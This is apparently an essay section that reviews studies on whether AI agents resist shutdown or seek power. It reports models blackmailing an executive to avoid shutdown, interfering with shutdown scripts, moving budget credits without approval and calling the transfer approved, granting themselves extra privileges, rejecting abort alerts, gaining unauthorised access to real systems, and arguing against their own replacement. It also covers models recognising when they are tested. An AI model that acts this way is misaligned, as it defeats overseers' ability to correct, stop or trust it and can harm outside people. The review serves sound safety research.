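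Mazeika and colleagues found one sign that current models might not accept changes to their values. Larger models were more averse to imagined futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, much as Häggström's paperclip maker would be. The researchers do not claim that current models actively resist such changes, and a dislike that a model expresses in a forced choice may affect its behaviour no more than its preference for pandas affected its essays.

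## Do current AI agents protect themselves and gather resources?

A model risks nothing by saying that it would dislike a change to its values, so researchers test what models do when something is at stake. They give a model tools and a job, then arrange for someone to switch it off or for its budget to run out. If instrumental convergence holds for these systems, they should tend to resist shutdown or take money, whatever the job is.

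### Blackmail and maths problems

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes the best-known test, *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's emails. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to pursue its goal. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone made this rarer but did not stop it.

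Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, ran a simpler test. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when Palisade told it to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied. In a later version, Palisade told the models that accepting shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Resistance fell, but xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time.

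These experiments show that some models can resist shutdown, but they provide much less evidence about why. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies, including Anthropic's, and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability estimate.

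Critics of the blackmail scenario mainly object that it left harm as the only way to protect the goal. A model that blackmailed the executive may have been trying to stay in operation, or it may have been solving the problem it was given. Some models reasoned about what was good for the company rather than about themselves. The models may also have been role-playing. An affair, a deadline and an incriminating email could come from a thriller, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers might continue the story without any interest in its own survival.

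Unclear instructions may explain much of the behaviour in Palisade's test. A model told to finish a set of problems might reasonably think that finishing them matters more than shutting down. The fall from 79 runs to 7 fits that explanation, but Grok 4's behaviour under the clearer instructions does not.

The blackmail result is also out of date for some models. According to Chin, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%, and recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test.

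### Does the behaviour depend on being useful?

If a model breaks a rule because doing so helps with its task, it should stop breaking the rule when that no longer helps. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built their experiment around this idea. They gave ten models seven office jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget was nearly spent. Each job had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts interfered with the controls that would shut down the machine the model was using.

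Each model did each job three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%). The table shows how this varied. Several of its counts were calculated from the total and the differences between conditions that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
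| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with success critical and existential language | 3 | 1.4% |
| Rule vaguely worded | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The most informative comparison is between the two conditions that permitted the shortcut and differed only in whether it was useful. Models used it at a rate of 8.1% when it was useful and 0.5% when it was useless. Instrumental reasoning would predict this difference, which is hard to explain if the models were acting out a story about rebellious machines. Blocking the official route raised the rate most, because the shortcut became the only way to finish the job. Dramatic language about the stakes had no such effect.

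The headline figure of 5.1% includes 18 runs in which the shortcut was allowed. The models broke the rule in only 17 of 840 runs (2%) when the rule was clear and the official route was open. Most agents that took a shortcut had tried the official route first.

The models also differed widely in how often they took the shortcut. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 17% of their runs and accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When the official route was blocked in the cloud budget job, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later.

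This is minor resource-gathering, comparable to an employee taking another department's office supplies without permission. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning against their users. A few models misreported their actions, for example by describing an unauthorised transfer as approved, but that does not establish that they meant to deceive anyone.

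### Taking more than the job needs

An agent could also gather power that its current task does not require, in case it is useful later. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested for this by making seven models administrators of a simulated computer system. Each model did a sequence of ten tasks, and the researchers counted only actions beyond what a task needed, such as a model giving itself lasting access or extra privileges. Each model completed the sequence ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

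A language model acting as judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of those cases. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate may be too high, because the model sometimes hallucinated instructions for the next task and started work on it. The rates could also be too low, because the correction assumes that the judge missed nothing in the other 2,749 tasks, and the reviewers checked only a sample of those. When the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge caught every case.

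In some conditions, the researchers warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. If the models had been protecting themselves, this should have increased power-seeking. The judge flagged 1% of tasks with the threat alone and 2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat, but mostly by repairing its earlier failures, and it openly stated why.

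The low rates, including Claude's power-seeking rate of about 1%, do not count resistance to changes of goal, which Azarm and colleagues recorded separately. This behaviour sounds much more alarming. During some tasks, the researchers sent the model a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 rejected about 40%.

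Claude's stated reason was that the alert looked like a trick, since it came as an ordinary user message and anyone who had seen the code could have copied it. People who run computer systems generally want an administrator to be suspicious of such messages, but also to stop when they tell it to. This test could not show whether Claude would have obeyed an order it accepted as genuine.

Models have also gone beyond their instructions on real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address for its task. Anthropic found recklessness and a tendency to explain away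 evidence that the systems were real, but no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created that case in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people, and models from other companies behaved similarly. None of these accounts describes hostility towards people, but the models pursued their tasks despite the harm.

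### Judging one's own replacement

Models showed much higher rates in a test where they only gave advice. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, showed 23 models the test scores of an AI system in use and of a possible replacement that was slightly better on average. Each model judged the same scores twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the current system when playing that system, but switching when playing the replacement.

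Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%, including GPT-5.2 at 61% and a version of Grok 4 Fast at 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 3.5%. Models often invented drawbacks to switching when they were the system in use, but dismissed the same drawbacks when they were the replacement.

The models may have scored high on this test because they took their role as an instruction to argue for that system, as a lawyer argues for whichever side hired her. Migliarini and colleagues partly answer this objection with a version in which the model judged the two systems as an outsider. Models playing the replacement mostly gave the same advice as they did as outsiders, but the most biased models gave different advice when they played the system in use. Something about facing replacement therefore changed their advice, although they could still have been defending an assigned role out of habit.

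One result fits Bostrom's view that keeping one's goals is more basic than survival. One model's rate fell from 77% to 68% when the researchers described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system, which might be expected to share its goals. Other results fit the theory poorly. The openly available model gpt-oss-20b scored 70% with little reasoning and 38% with a lot, although an agent that reasons from its goal to the need to survive should do so more reliably when it thinks for longer. General ability made no clear difference.

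A low rate doesn't always show good judgement either. In a version with real models and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some that scored worse.

### Why low rates do not settle the matter

The rates in these studies range from zero to about 90%, partly because the researchers counted different things. The low rates from the more realistic tests are the most reassuring, but there are several reasons to be careful with them.

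Even an observed rate of zero leaves the true rate uncertain. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but a model that takes one in 1.8% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of taking none in 168 (0.982¹⁶⁸ ≈ 0.05). At a rate of 1.8%, a million similar jobs would produce about 18,000 shortcuts.

A more serious problem is that models often recognise tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but they could detect a model's suspicions only if it wrote them down. Anthropic also looks for signs inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to something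 it chose to do, compared with 32–36% for earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, an omission that cheema criticises.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they are being tested. Chin reports that in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right. The low rates in other studies could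 therefore be lower or higher than the rates in real use.

Reading a model's reasoning is one way to check, but it may not stay possible. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

The theory also makes its strongest predictions about agents with far more power than these. The steelworks planner expects to make 9.2 million paperclips if it leaves its owners able to close the site. Suppose it could try to make closure impossible. If it succeeds, it makes 10 million paperclips, and if it fails, the owners close the site after 2 million. With a chance *p* of success, the attempt is worth

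10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p* million paperclips,

which is more than 9.2 million only if *p* is above 90%. A planner with an 80% chance of success would obey its owners every time. One with a 95% chance would resist them, even though it had exactly the same goal. Any number of tests on the weaker planner would give a rate of zero.

An agent that can gain 500 credits in a sandbox is in a similar position to the weaker planner. Each task in *SysAdmin* allowed at most 25 turns, which left little time for extra privileges to become useful. Uuk and colleagues conclude that their review does not disconfirm the theoretical arguments, since the behaviour might appear only in systems more capable than any tested so far.

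### What would count against the theory?

That conclusion is fair, but if high rates support the theory and low rates only show that the models are too weak, no experiment on current models could count against it.

Evidence cannot work in only one direction. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that very capable agents will usually seek power. They also think that, if this is true, there is a 10% chance that tests of today's models will find high rates, and that if it is false the chance is 5%. (All these figures are invented.) A high rate would raise their confidence to

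(0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 67%.

A low rate would lower it to

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49%.

The low rate still has an effect, but a much smaller one, because they expected it either way. Anyone who treats the blackmail experiment as important evidence for the theory has to accept that the low rates in later, more realistic tests are at least some evidence against it.

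Supporters could make the theory easier to test by stating predictions in advance, such as that agents will break rules more often when doing so is useful. *Instrumental Choices* tested this prediction. If the rate of rule-breaking had stayed at 8.1% when the shortcut was useless, the prediction would have failed and the behaviour would have needed another explanation.

Supporters could also predict that power-seeking will increase as agents become more capable and have more to gain from it, unless training counteracts this. The evidence so far is mixed. In *SysAdmin*, the rate rose from 1% in tasks of up to five turns to 8.7% in tasks of 16 to 20, although some of the increase may come from Gemini's confusion about its instructions. *Instrumental Choices* found that prompts emphasising the importance of success had no effect, but such prompts may not change what a model has to gain.

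None of these experiments directly tests whether agents with unrelated final goals converge on the same behaviour, because researchers gave the models ordinary jobs and did not control their final goals, if they had any. A better test would train capable agents to pursue several unrelated long-term goals and give them all the same realistic chance to gain resources or avoid shutdown. If most agents passed up that chance, even when taking it would clearly have served their goals and nobody had trained them to refuse, that would be strong evidence that the theory predicts agents' behaviour poorly.

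Supporters might reply that such agents were not really pursuing goals. They would then need to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal without relying on whether it seeks power, and to choose that measure before seeing the results.
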